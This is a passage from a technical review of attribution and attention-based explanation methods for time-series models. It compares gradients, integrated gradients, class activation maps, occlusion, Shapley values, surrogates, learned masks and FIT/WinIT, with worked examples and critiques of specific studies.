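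The curve was far from random, though, since each day's curve had an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean curve over all days. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the future weather with its training average, the curve became almost flat and the ratio at the observed peak fell from 1.16 to 1.00. They take this as evidence that the weights respond to the weather and don't just follow a fixed pattern over the hours. Their conclusion holds, but the flattening is less informative than it looks. The calendar values concern holidays and school terms, so they are presumably the same for every hour of a day. Once the weather is constant too, the 24 tokens are practically identical, and the softmax must give them nearly equal weights.

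They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, on the 30 days that all runs had in common.

| Seed | Median error of forecast peak (hours) | Median error of attention maximum (hours) | Attention exactly right | Correlation with mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 10.0% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 16.7% | 0.89 |

The forecast was closer to the observed peak in all three runs, but the size of the gap clearly varied between runs. With seed 2 alone, attention would have looked like a rough guide to the peak. The study also covers only one month of one dataset.

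These results refute the idea that the model forecasts the peak for the hour it attends to most, but they are not evidence that the model ignores its attention weights. A single query produces a single vector, from which the model computes all 24 hourly forecasts, so the weight on an hour is not tied to the forecast for that hour. Heat at noon, for example, might well raise demand in the evening. The model can also learn the timing of the peak from past demand, which reaches the forecast through a separate path. Copying the peak hour from a week earlier was also right on 51.6% of the days.

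Testing whether the forecast relies on the highlighted hour would require changing the weather at that hour, or blocking its token, and recording how the forecast changes. Akamatsu and Yamanaka came close to this test when they replaced the weather, but they measured the change in the attention weights rather than in the forecast. They acknowledge that they have not causally established the model's use of the weights.

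They also tested whether the attention curve could warn of a poor forecast. If forecasts tended to be worse when the attended hour was far from the forecast peak, an operator could use that gap as a warning without claiming that attention explains the forecast. The rank correlation between the gap and the forecast's error was only 0.08, so the gap was not a useful warning in this test.

### Masking the most attended variables

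Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) used Serrano and Smith's method in *CVTA* and got a more favourable result. Their model forecasts the next measurement of each variable for intensive care patients. A nurse may record heart rate every few minutes, while a laboratory may measure lactate twice a day. For each variable, the model keeps the last value, the time since it was measured and the slope between the last two values. One attention branch handles the values and another handles the slopes, and both assign weights to variables.

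In a dataset with 37 variables, Joshi and Hauskrecht erased the three most attended variables for each forecast and rescaled the remaining weights. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), to nearly twenty times the model's ordinary error of about 0.0023. Erasing the three least attended variables lowered the error by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

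The first number is evidence that the forecasts depend on attention. If they had depended on it as little as the decisions of many recurrent text models do, erasing the top three weights would have changed them little. The second number adds almost nothing because, by the erasure formula, removing weights close to zero has almost no effect in nearly any model, whether or not its large weights are in the right order.

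A harder test would compare these results with erasing three variables at random, or the three with the largest gradients. Serrano and Smith used both controls, and the gradient ranking was the one that revealed the weakness of attention in their models. The appendix on *CVTA*'s erasure test includes neither, so erasing three variables with moderate weights might have raised the error even more.

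Rescaling may also account for some of the increase in error. In one of the paper's case studies, the three largest weights add up to 0.495. Erasing them and rescaling the rest would almost double every other weight, producing a mixture of variables that may not have occurred in the model's training data. The effect of erasure also varied widely between forecast variables. The squared error for oxygen saturation rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0015 to 0.1996, while the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose by only 19%. The confidence interval is narrow because there were many forecasts, and it does not show this variation.

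The model's attention weights do not depend on the measured values, which enter only the weighted sum. The queries depend only on which variable the model is forecasting, and the keys depend on how long ago each variable was measured and whether it was measured at all. Two patients with the same variables measured at the same times therefore receive identical weights, even if one is dying and the other is well.

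In the case study, the patient has a dangerously high lactate level, and the model's largest weight, 0.22, is on bicarbonate. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain this by noting that bicarbonate buffers the blood when lactate accumulates. But a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have the same weight on bicarbonate, so the weight cannot be a response to this patient's acidosis. It may still reflect a sensible general association between the two variables.

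An ablation in the same paper suggests that the weights may not need to vary much between patients. When Joshi and Hauskrecht set all elapsed times to zero, the weights could depend on little more than which variables had been measured and how far ahead the forecast was, yet the error on the 37-variable dataset rose only from 0.00226 to 0.00241. Timing matters much more on a dataset with readings to the nearest second, where the error rose by 69%.

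The model makes its forecast by adding the outputs of its two branches to the last value of the variable, which bypasses attention. For the patient with high lactate, the last value was 16.96 and the branches added 4.13 and 0.24, so most of the forecast of 21.33 came from outside the attention weights. The erasure test is therefore evidence about which variables affect the predicted change. It does not support colouring a segment of a patient's history, because the model keeps at most a value and a slope for each variable.

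### Attention over sequences of events

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with other ways of scoring the events in a history. The benchmark is useful because it applies the same test to several transformers, but its sequences consist of events such as videos watched or films rated, so the results may not carry over to smooth real-valued series.

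The test sorts the events in each sequence by score and divides them into groups of about 5% of the sequence each. It masks one group at a time and records the predicted probability of the chosen class or item. The measure is the correlation between a group's average score and the average probability after masking it. A value near −1 means the probability is lowest when high-scored events are masked, as it should be. Random rankings average close to zero.

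Attention tracing starts from the last event and uses rollout to combine the attention weights of all layers and heads. Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers designed for recommendation, while the plain transformer is general-purpose.

| Model | Scoring method | KuaiRand, 100 events | KuaiRand, 1,000 events | MovieLens, 200 events |
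|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Attention tracing | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Plain transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |

On the shorter video histories, attention tracing scored +0.93 for the plain transformer and −0.75 for BERT4Rec. Pandey and colleagues call the first result anti-faithful. According to the appendix, SASRec and BERT4Rec were trained only on the film data, yet the paper gives video scores for both, which makes the comparison between models on the video data less reliable. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the plain transformer's own scores. The same kind of model scored +0.93 on videos and −0.95 on films, so the architecture cannot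 be the only cause of the difference.

A correlation of +0.93 is also strong. It means that masking the most attended events left a higher class probability than masking the least attended ones. This could happen if the model attends strongly to events that count against the class, such as videos that a user quickly abandoned. Attention weights have no sign, so such events would appear important, and this would count as an error in the test. The improvement with Grad-SAM fits this explanation because gradients have a sign, but it would equally fit a model in which large weights fell on vectors with little effect.

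The test takes its scores from one model and its probabilities after masking from a second model, which was trained to cope with missing events. This avoids giving a model inputs unlike its training data, but it assumes that both models rely on the same events, and the results of Madhyastha and Jain make that doubtful. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it can be close to −1 even if masking the top group lowers the probability by a thousandth.

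Pandey and colleagues attribute Grad-SAM's decline on long histories to the softmax, whose weights become more even as a sequence grows, but their results only partly support this explanation. For the plain transformer, the correlation weakened unevenly, from −0.95 at 300 events to −0.37 at 500, −0.67 at 750 and −0.31 at 1,000. The table shows no decline for the other two transformers.

### Why the results differ

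Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Suppose the heartbeat classifier that relies on a recorder click has a recurrent network before its attention layer, which carries the click into every later hidden vector. Flattening the click in the input still lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.08, as before. But erasing the attention weights on time points 20 to 34 might change nothing, because the later vectors also contain the click. An attention highlight could then fall almost anywhere on the trace without affecting the output. If the classifier didn't mix information across time points before attention, erasing those weights would remove the click, and a test would probably find attention faithful.

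The rest comes from differences in the claims being tested. A demand model might put most of its attention on noon but forecast a peak at 7 p.m., and blocking the noon token might lower the forecast peak by a tenth. Its attention would then fail a test of whether it falls on the peak but pass an erasure test. Someone could also find a different set of weights that gives the same forecast, and a copy trained with another seed might attend to 4 p.m. These findings could all be true at once. A positive result such as Joshi and Hauskrecht's therefore doesn't contradict a negative one such as Akamatsu and Yamanaka's.

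### Correcting the weights

A raw weight leaves out the effect of the vector it multiplies, and several proposed corrections account for that effect. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, mentions one that uses the length of each transformed vector. In the earlier example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this would help if the second vector were much longer than the first. But length doesn't show whether a vector raises or lowers the model's output, and a long vector may point in a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Another correction removes the part of the weights that cancels out in the weighted sum, which removes some of the freedom to vary the weights that Jain and Wallace's search relied on.

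Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference to the actual input, can also be applied to the attention matrix. Ouyang and colleagues describe this version, which they credit to Hao and colleagues. For the attention matrix *A* of one head, the scores are

Attr(*A*) = *A* ⊙ ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*αA*) / ∂*A*] d*α*,

where *F* is the model's output and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The calculation starts with all the weights at zero and scales them up together until they reach their actual values. At each step it records how strongly the output responds to each weight. It then averages these responses and multiplies them by the weights.

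In the linear example, the response to each weight is constant, so the scores equal the contributions, 0.08 and 0.40. If the first effect is −0.3, the first score becomes −0.24, and the highlight can show that this segment counts against the class. The scores always add up to *F*(*A*) − *F*(0), the difference between the actual output and the output with all the weights at zero. Hao and colleagues found that the scores were better than raw attention at identifying which heads a model needs.

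The weak point is *F*(0), because a standard transformer's residual connections and other heads stay active when one head's weights are zero, as Ouyang and colleagues' design already illustrated. Suppose the model's output is 0.96 with the actual weights and 0.90 with the weights at zero. The scores then add up to only 0.06 and explain only the rise from 0.90 to 0.96. A plot with its colour scale fitted to the range of these scores would not show this. The path also passes through sets of weights that add up to less than one, which no softmax produces. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each erasure to avoid this kind of input.

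Corrected weights still apply to hidden vectors, and the vector at time point 100 may hold information from far away in the series. *Order in the Court* also cites Bastings and Filippova, who question why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. Such methods can score the input directly, without using the attention weights.

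## How attribution methods score time points and segments

An attribution method may score a time point or segment by how the chosen output responds to a tiny change in it, by how the output responds to its removal, or by the average response over many removals. Two methods can therefore rank the same segments differently even when both work as intended.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one time point changes slightly. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, give the usual score, known as saliency, as

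*w*ᵢ = |∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ|.

Saliency is among the scores that take the least computation, because one forward pass through the network computes the output and one backward pass gives the gradient for every time point.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, which can differ greatly from the effect of a large change. Suppose the classifier's probability rises by 0.3 for each unit of the recorder click's height until it reaches 0.9 at a height of 3, and then stays constant. For a click of height 5, the gradient is zero, although removing the click would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.

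Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, avoids this by following the output all the way from a reference series *b* to the actual series *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*.

If the reference has no click, the gradient is 0.3 along the first three-fifths of the path and zero along the rest. The average gradient is 0.18, so the score is 5 × 0.18 = 0.9. The scores of all time points add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at steps along the path, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as saliency.

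Gradients can also be noisy. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, describe SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the input several times and averages the gradients. They also describe methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards from the output using fixed rules for each type of layer. These methods are also fast, but someone has to choose the rules.

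In recurrent networks, gradients tend to shrink as they propagate back through time. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) found in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* that integrated gradients mostly picked out recent measurements in hospital records, and they think shrinking gradients are the likely cause. A highlight near the end of a series may therefore be partly a by-product of the network's architecture.

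These methods remain in use. For example, *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) compares its explanations of forecasts with those from integrated gradients, and Meng and colleagues build segments from saliency scores.

### Class activation maps

Many convolutional classifiers end by averaging each filter's output over time and passing the averages to a linear layer. If *A*ₘ(*t*) is the output of filter *m* at position *t*, and *w*ₘ is the weight of that filter for the chosen class, the class score is a constant plus the average over *t* of

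CAM(*t*) = Σₘ *w*ₘ*A*ₘ(*t*).

This sum is the class activation map, which researchers first used for images in 2016. It shows how much each position in the last convolutional layer adds to the class score, and it needs only a forward pass. If two filters output 0.6 and 0.1 at a position, and their weights for a class are 2 and −1, the position's value on that class's map is 1.1. If their weights for another class are −1 and 3, the position's value on that class's map is −0.3.

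Grad-CAM replaces the weights with averaged gradients, so it also works for networks without this final structure, but it requires a backward pass. Its standard version sets negative values to zero. As with attention weights, a bright position may reflect anything in its receptive field. If the network uses pooling, the map has fewer positions than the series has time points, so software stretches it to the length of the series.

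In a model for multivariate series, the first convolutional layer usually mixes the channels, so the class activation map has one value per position and can't show which of the twelve ECG leads mattered. In 2022, Boniol and colleagues introduced dCAM, a dimension-wise class activation map that scores each channel separately. Their network receives the channels in several arrangements at once. They shuffle the channels many times, compute a map for each shuffle with one forward pass, and record how each channel's activation varies with its place in the arrangement. A channel whose activation depends strongly on its place gets a high score.

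### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces a segment *S* and measures the response defined at the start, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). The method comes from Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 work on images. It needs one run of the model per segment, plus one for the original series. A heartbeat of 360 time points therefore needs 19 runs if it is split into 18 segments of 20 points, and 361 runs if every time point is a segment.

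In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) use a version of occlusion that replaces each value with a random number from a uniform distribution. They add a variant that draws replacements from the same variable's values elsewhere in the data, because the random numbers can be implausible.

Occlusion scores a segment by how much the output drops when only that segment is removed. Suppose an ECG contains two abnormal beats, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing one beat leaves the probability at 0.9, so each beat scores 0. If the classifier instead assigns 0.9 only when both beats are present, removing either one lowers the probability to 0. Each beat then scores 0.9, and the two scores add up to twice the output.

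### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are segments or time points, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the players in the set *S* keep their original values. For *n* players, the score of player *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the same as starting with every segment replaced, restoring them one at a time in random order, and averaging the change in output when segment *i* comes back.

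If the classifier needs only one of the two abnormal beats, and either will do, whichever returns first adds 0.9 and the other adds nothing. Each beat comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.45. If the classifier needs both, whichever returns second adds 0.9, and each beat again scores 0.45. The scores now add up to 0.9 in both cases, but they no longer show whether the classifier needs one beat or both.

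Calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of players. There are 262,144 sets for eighteen patches and more than 10¹⁰⁸ for 360 time points. KernelSHAP (2017) therefore estimates the scores by running the model on a sample of the sets.

Bento and colleagues adapted SHAP to recurrent models in TimeSHAP. They applied it to a model that detects criminal takeovers of bank accounts from each account's history of logins, transactions and settings changes. Among 1,000 histories that the model had flagged, the median length was 138.5 events. The researchers allowed 32,000 sets of events per history, which is enough to calculate scores exactly for up to about 15 events. Only 10% of the histories were that short.

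To shorten the rest, they split each history into an older and a more recent part and calculate the Shapley values of the two parts, which takes only four sets. They start with just the newest event in the recent part and move the boundary back until the older part's score is below 0.025 in absolute value. The older events then count as a single player. This cut the median number of players to 14 and raised the share of histories with exact values to 58.3%. The spread of the scores over ten repeated runs, relative to their mean, fell from 1.71 to 0.98, which is still large. The rule may also merge important events, because older events with scores of +0.2 and −0.2 would cancel out.

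In one flagged history of 286 events with a model score of 0.84, the newest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. Fraud analysts recognise a settings change followed by a login and a transaction as a typical account takeover. The scores for variables showed that the model relied heavily on the client's age. This prompted a separate audit, which found a difference in false-positive rates for older clients.

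TimeSHAP can also score single cells, each of which is one variable at one event. A history of 60 events with 10 variables has 600 cells, far too many to treat separately. Bento and colleagues therefore first find the most important events and variables, then treat only the cells where these cross as separate players and combine the rest into groups. Two important events and three important variables give six single cells and seven groups, or 13 players in all. The method assumes that the important cells lie at these crossings. If a cell matters greatly but its event has a low total score, the cell is grouped with others and gets no score of its own.

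Other methods use different players. In WindowSHAP (2022), each player is a window of consecutive time points. In *ShapeX* (2025), each is a segment that matches a shapelet learned from the training data, and in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), each is a group of related variables over one segment. *GroupSegment-SHAP* compares its scores with those of WindowSHAP, TimeSHAP and KernelSHAP, and Li and colleagues also compare their results with TimeSHAP. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes another way to save computing time, by restricting the calculation to a smaller game over fewer time intervals.

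### Local linear surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network on altered copies of one series. The best-known method is LIME (2016). For time series, a program switches segments on and off at random, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if segment *i* keeps its values and 0 if it does not. The coefficients *w*ᵢ are the scores. The fit minimises

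Σ_z *π*(*z*) [*f*(*h*(*z*)) − *g*(*z*)]²,

where *h*(*z*) is the altered series and *π*(*z*) is its weight. A thousand altered copies need a thousand runs of the network, and the fit itself takes little time. TS-MULE (2021) applies this approach to forecasting models, and LIMESegment (2022) applies it to classifiers.

KernelSHAP minimises the same error with a particular set of weights. Bento and colleagues give them as

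*π*(*z*) = (*m* − 1) / [C(*m*, |*z*|) |*z*| (*m* − |*z*|)],

where *m* is the number of segments, |*z*| is the number switched on, and C(*m*, |*z*|) is the number of ways to choose them. With eighteen segments, a copy with one segment on has 12,870 times the weight of a copy with nine on. LIME instead gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The scores can therefore differ even if both methods use the same altered copies and the same outputs.

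In the example of the two abnormal beats, suppose the intact series has a weight of 1, each copy with one beat missing has a weight of 0.5, and the copy without either beat has a weight of 0.1. The fitted coefficient for each beat is 0.18 if either beat is enough for the classifier and 0.72 if it needs both. These scores distinguish the two classifiers, but they would change with the weights. The fit is also poor. When either beat is enough, the surrogate predicts 0.6 for the copy without either beat, while the classifier outputs 0. A published highlight should therefore include the surrogate's error.

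Li and colleagues fit a separate linear surrogate for every channel and every step of a forecast. They suggest such surrogates become inaccurate when forecasts depend on the past in a strongly nonlinear way.

### Learned masks

A mask method searches for a small part of the series that is enough to preserve the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced Dynamask in 2021. It learns a matrix *M* with a value between 0 and 1 for each variable at each time point, by minimising

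*D*[*f*(*x*), *f*(*M* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x̃*)] + *λ*ₐ ‖sort(*M*) − *r*ₐ‖² + *λ*_c Σ |*m*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ|.

The first term is the difference between the model's original output and its output for the masked series, where *x̃* holds the replacement values. The second sorts the mask values and compares them with a list *r*ₐ in which a fraction *a* of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. The third penalizes jumps in the mask values between neighbouring time points, so the mask tends to form segments. The search takes hundreds of forward and backward passes for each series.

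The fraction *a* affects how much the highlight covers. If *a* is 10%, the mask on a heartbeat of 360 time points should mark about 36 of them. The recorder click lasts only 15, so the mask will also mark about 21 others, even if they don't matter. One can instead try several fractions and keep the smallest that preserves the output well enough, but this requires a definition of "well enough". Leung and colleagues also point out that the learned masks are almost binary, so they hardly rank the time points they select.

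If either of two abnormal beats is enough for the model's prediction, a small mask can keep the first or the second with the same error. Which one it keeps depends on chance details of the search. A reader who sees only one beat highlighted would probably conclude that the model ignores the other.

### Changes in the prediction over time

Some models update their prediction whenever new measurements arrive, such as a patient's risk of dying in intensive care. Tonekaboni and colleagues' method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), scores a new measurement by how well it accounts for the latest update on its own. For a set of variables *S* at time *t*, the score is

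*I*(*S*, *t*) = KL[*p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ) ‖ *p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ₋₁)] − KL[*p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ) ‖ *p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ₋₁, *x*_S,ₜ)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term measures the size of the whole update, and the second measures how much of it remains unexplained when the model is given only the new values of *S*.

Suppose the predicted risk was 0.2 an hour ago and is 0.8 now. The prediction would be 0.7 with only the new heart rate and 0.1 with only the new blood pressure. The first term is 0.83. The second is 0.03 for heart rate and 1.36 for blood pressure, so the score is 0.81 for heart rate and −0.53 for blood pressure. A negative score means the measurement alone would have moved the prediction away from its new value.

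To estimate the risk with only the heart rate, Tonekaboni and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to produce plausible values for the other variables given past observations and the new heart rate. They average the model's output over several of these samples. The generator is trained only once, but the model has to be run several times for each score.

FIT can't give a positive score when the prediction stays the same, because its first term is then zero. It therefore misses a measurement whose effect comes later. Leung and colleagues designed WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) for such delays. They first define the effect on the prediction at time *b* of removing a variable from time *a* up to *b*:

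*i*(*a*, *b*) = ‖*p*(*y*_b | *X*₁:_b) − *p*(*y*_b | *X*₁:_b without *S* from *a* to *b*)‖₁.

This adds up the absolute changes in all class probabilities. The score for the single time *a* is the difference

*I*(*a*, *b*) = *i*(*a*, *b*) − *i*(*a* + 1, *b*),

and for the newest time point it is simply *i*(*b*, *b*). WinIT then averages the scores of an observation over the predictions in a window of *N* time points. A trained generator again supplies the replacement values, and the run time grows in proportion to *N*.

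Suppose a spike in heart rate at time 3 changes the prediction at time 5. Removing the heart rate from time 3 onwards changes the probabilities by 1.2 in total, while removing it from time 4 onwards changes them by only 0.1. The spike's score is the difference, 1.1. Removing the heart rate from time 2 onwards also changes the probabilities by 1.2, so time 2 scores zero.

For one prediction, these differences add up to the effect of removing the variable over the whole window. WinIT therefore divides that effect much as a Shapley value does, but it removes time points in a single order, from newest to oldest. This order matters when observations can substitute for one another. If the model sees two abnormal beats and either is enough for its prediction, the prediction changes only once the earlier beat is removed too, so WinIT attributes the whole effect to the earlier beat.

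| Method | Scores if either beat is enough | Scores if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Linear surrogate, weighted as above | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.72 and 0.72 |
| Small learned mask | Keeps one of the two | Has to keep both |
| WinIT, for one later prediction | 1.8 and 0 | 0 and 1.8 |

WinIT's values reach 1.8 because they count the 0.9 change in each class's probability. All five rows describe the same two models correctly. *Sparseness optimized feature importance for time series classification* (2026) reports a related result for rankings of segments by how quickly removing them degrades the model. There is only one best ranking if we assume modularity, which normally means that the segments' effects add up. Without that assumption, several rankings can be equally good. For example, when either beat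 is enough, the output falls to zero after the second removal, whichever beat is removed first.

### From time points to segments

Saliency, integrated gradients and many other methods first assign one score to each time point. These scores often vary sharply between neighboring points. Grouping the points into segments makes the plot easier to read but requires a rule for combining their scores.

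Suppose two neighbouring time points score 0.4 each, and ten neighbouring time points elsewhere score 0.1 each.

| Segment | Sum | Mean | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two time points at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ten time points at 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As with the eye and head movements earlier, the longer segment ranks first by summed score and the shorter one by mean score. If the scores come from integrated gradients, the sum is the segment's share of the difference in output and the mean is its share per time point. Both are valid, but a plot that marks "the most important segment" needs a label showing which one it uses.

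A program can also choose the segments first and score each as a unit, as Shapley methods and surrogates usually do. A segment's score then generally differs from the sum of the scores of its smaller pieces. Suppose a trace contains three abnormal beats and any one of them is enough for a probability of 0.9. If the program scores each beat separately, each gets a Shapley value of 0.3, so the first two total 0.6. If it groups the first two into one segment, that segment and the third beat each get 0.45, even though the model and the series are the same.

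The simplest segments are windows of equal length. *LOMATCE* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio) perturbs random segments instead, because fixed windows can miss important patterns. Change-point methods place boundaries where the data change. Binary segmentation, for example, finds the strongest change in the whole series, splits there, and repeats the search in each part.

Another way to segment a series uses the matrix profile, which records the distance from each short window to the most similar window elsewhere in the series. TS-MULE offers segmentations of this kind. LIMESegment's method, NNSegment, also finds each window's nearest neighbour, and marks a boundary where adjacent windows have different neighbours. All these methods set boundaries from the series alone, without using the classifier. If the classifier responds to the jump from a flat baseline into the QRS complex, a change-point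 method might place a boundary at the jump and split that pattern between two segments.

### Does the segmentation method matter?

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight segmentation methods. They calculated Shapley values on five datasets, with series of 150 to 4,767 time points, for four classifiers: a convolutional network, a random forest and two methods that extract features before classifying. They judged the explanations by replacing time points in order of their scores and recording how the output changed.

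For most combinations of classifier and dataset, the choice of segmentation made little or no difference. Equal-length segments were usually as good as the alternatives or better, and they take almost no time to compute. Papadeas and colleagues say this is mainly because the other methods often produced similar segments. The main exception was the convolutional network on the dataset of star light curves, which had the longest series. Three of the methods produced very uneven segments for this dataset, and these did worse or better than the rest depending on which values replaced the time points in the test.

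They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method, but this claim has much weaker support than the result on equal-length segments. Their reported comparisons vary the segmentation method, the replacement values and the test, but none varies the number of segments for a given method. The claim is still plausible, because the number of segments limits how precisely a highlight can locate what mattered. If a light curve with 4,767 time points is divided into ten equal segments, each is 476 or 477 time points long, and no score can show which part of a segment mattered.

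Their third finding concerns the step back from segments to time points, which their tests require. One option is to give every time point the full score *φ*_S of its segment. The scores inside the segment then add up to |*S*|*φ*_S, where |*S*| is its length, so a segment of 100 time points counts a hundred times. Papadeas and colleagues propose to divide by the length instead:

*φ*ᵢ = *φ*_S / |*S*|.

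This is the same choice as the one between sum and mean. If the two-point segment in the table above had a Shapley value of 0.8 and the ten-point segment had 1.0, copying each segment's value to its time points would rank the ten points first. Dividing each value by the segment's length would rank the two points first, with 0.4 each compared with 0.1 for each of the ten.

Dividing a segment's score by its length improved the test results in most cases. The gains were largest for the star data and the eye-movement recordings, where segment lengths varied most, and results barely changed when segments were equal in length. Part of the gain arises because the tests replace a set share of the time points at each step. If a test can replace only two time points, it removes all of a two-point segment but only a fifth of a ten-point one, so segments with a high effect per time point score better.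 The result supports dividing by length when a highlight has to be short, but it doesn't show that the mean is a better measure of a segment's total effect.

### Extracting segments from point scores

Meng and colleagues' method, Implet (May 2025), finds segments after another method has scored the time points. The scores are normalised, and a segment from *l* to *r* has the value

*s*(*l*, *r*) = Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + *λ*(*r* − *l* + 1),

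where the sum runs over its time points. The second term favours longer segments and allows small gaps with scores near zero. A segment qualifies if *s* is at least *φ*, which here is a threshold and not a Shapley value. Meng and colleagues set *λ* to 0.1 and *φ* to 1, and allow lengths from 3 time points up to half the series. The program looks for the first time point with a score of at least *φ*, chooses the end point with the largest *s*, and continues the search after that segment.

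Under the rule as printed, the largest *s* always belongs to the longest segment allowed, because adding a time point never lowers the sum of absolute scores and always adds *λ*. Yet Meng and colleagues report segments that are typically 3 time points long on a dataset with 24 time points per series, where the limit is 12. Their program probably uses a different rule, for example one without the absolute value.

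| Length | *s* with absolute scores | *s* with signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

With absolute scores the segment keeps growing, and with signed scores it stops after three time points.

The extracted segments also depend on the method that supplied the scores. Meng and colleagues found that LIME and KernelSHAP often gave sparse, fragmented scores, which made good segments harder to find. Meng and colleagues also explicitly assume that the point scores are accurate, so Implet cannot correct a score that misrepresents the model.

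One way to summarise many series is to group similar segments by both shape and score. The score matters because the same shape may affect the model differently in another context. In a dataset of hand movements, this produced two groups for each class, one of rising segments and one of falling segments.

### Several highlights for one prediction

A highlight also depends on which output is chosen and how negative scores are treated. Suppose a classifier assigns a heartbeat a probability of 0.55 for premature ventricular contraction, 0.35 for a paced beat and 0.10 for a normal beat. When all segments are replaced, the probabilities become 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The Shapley values might be as follows.

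| Segment | Premature | Paced | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short spike before the QRS complex | −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Wide QRS complex | +0.45 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| Flat stretch where the P wave would be | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

Each row adds up to zero because the three probabilities add up to one. Each column adds up to the change in one probability from the replaced series to the actual one.

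The highlights for this prediction depend on which scores are plotted. For the predicted class, a plot of positive scores marks the QRS complex and then the flat stretch. A plot of absolute scores puts the spike second but doesn't show that it counts against the prediction. For the paced class, the spike ranks first. If a doctor wants to know why the model chose "premature" over "paced", the relevant scores are the differences between the first two columns: −0.50 for the spike, +0.40 for the QRS complex and +0.30 for the flat stretch. The spike has the largest of these differences in absolute value.

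The sign of a score also means different things in different methods. A negative Shapley value means that the segment lowers the chosen output on average. Bento and colleagues, for example, found that variables related to account security lowered the fraud score. A negative FIT score means that a measurement alone predicts the latest update badly, whether the risk rose or fell. Saliency scores have no sign. Of the two tests that Papadeas and colleagues used, one ranks time points by absolute score, and the other ignores time points with zero or negative scores.

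Forecasts multiply the number of possible highlights. Li and colleagues score the 128 most recent time points for each of 72 forecast steps, which gives 9,216 scores. Their own method doesn't measure the effect of the input on the forecast directly. It records how much the model's hidden vector changes as the input window moves along the series, and converts these changes into scores with weights that decay with age:

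*S*(*j*, *h*) = Σₐ *m*ₜ₋₁₋ₐ exp(−*a*/*s*ₕ), for *a* from 0 to *j* − 1.

Here *j* is how far back a time point lies, *h* is the forecast step, *m* is the size of each change, and *s*ₕ grows with *h*. A softmax then turns the scores for each forecast step into shares. Because every term is zero or positive, this formula never gives an older time point a lower score than a newer one. But the published map concentrates on recent time points, so the printed index may be reversed. Even with the index corrected, the forecast step affects the scores only through the decay rate, so the differences between steps come from the chosen formula, not from the individual forecasts.

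### What the methods leave unspecified

A highlight can be reproduced only if the analyst states which model output was explained, how positive and negative scores were handled, and how scores were combined across time points. Each method also requires its own choices, and even after those are made, some questions about the model remain open.

| Method | Further choices | Left open by the scores |
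|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How much to smooth the noise | The effect of a large change |
| Integrated gradients | Reference series and path | The effect of removing one segment while the rest stays |
| Class activation maps | Layer, and for dCAM the number of shuffles | Which input time points inside the receptive field matter |
| Occlusion | Segments and replacement values | The effect of removing several segments together |
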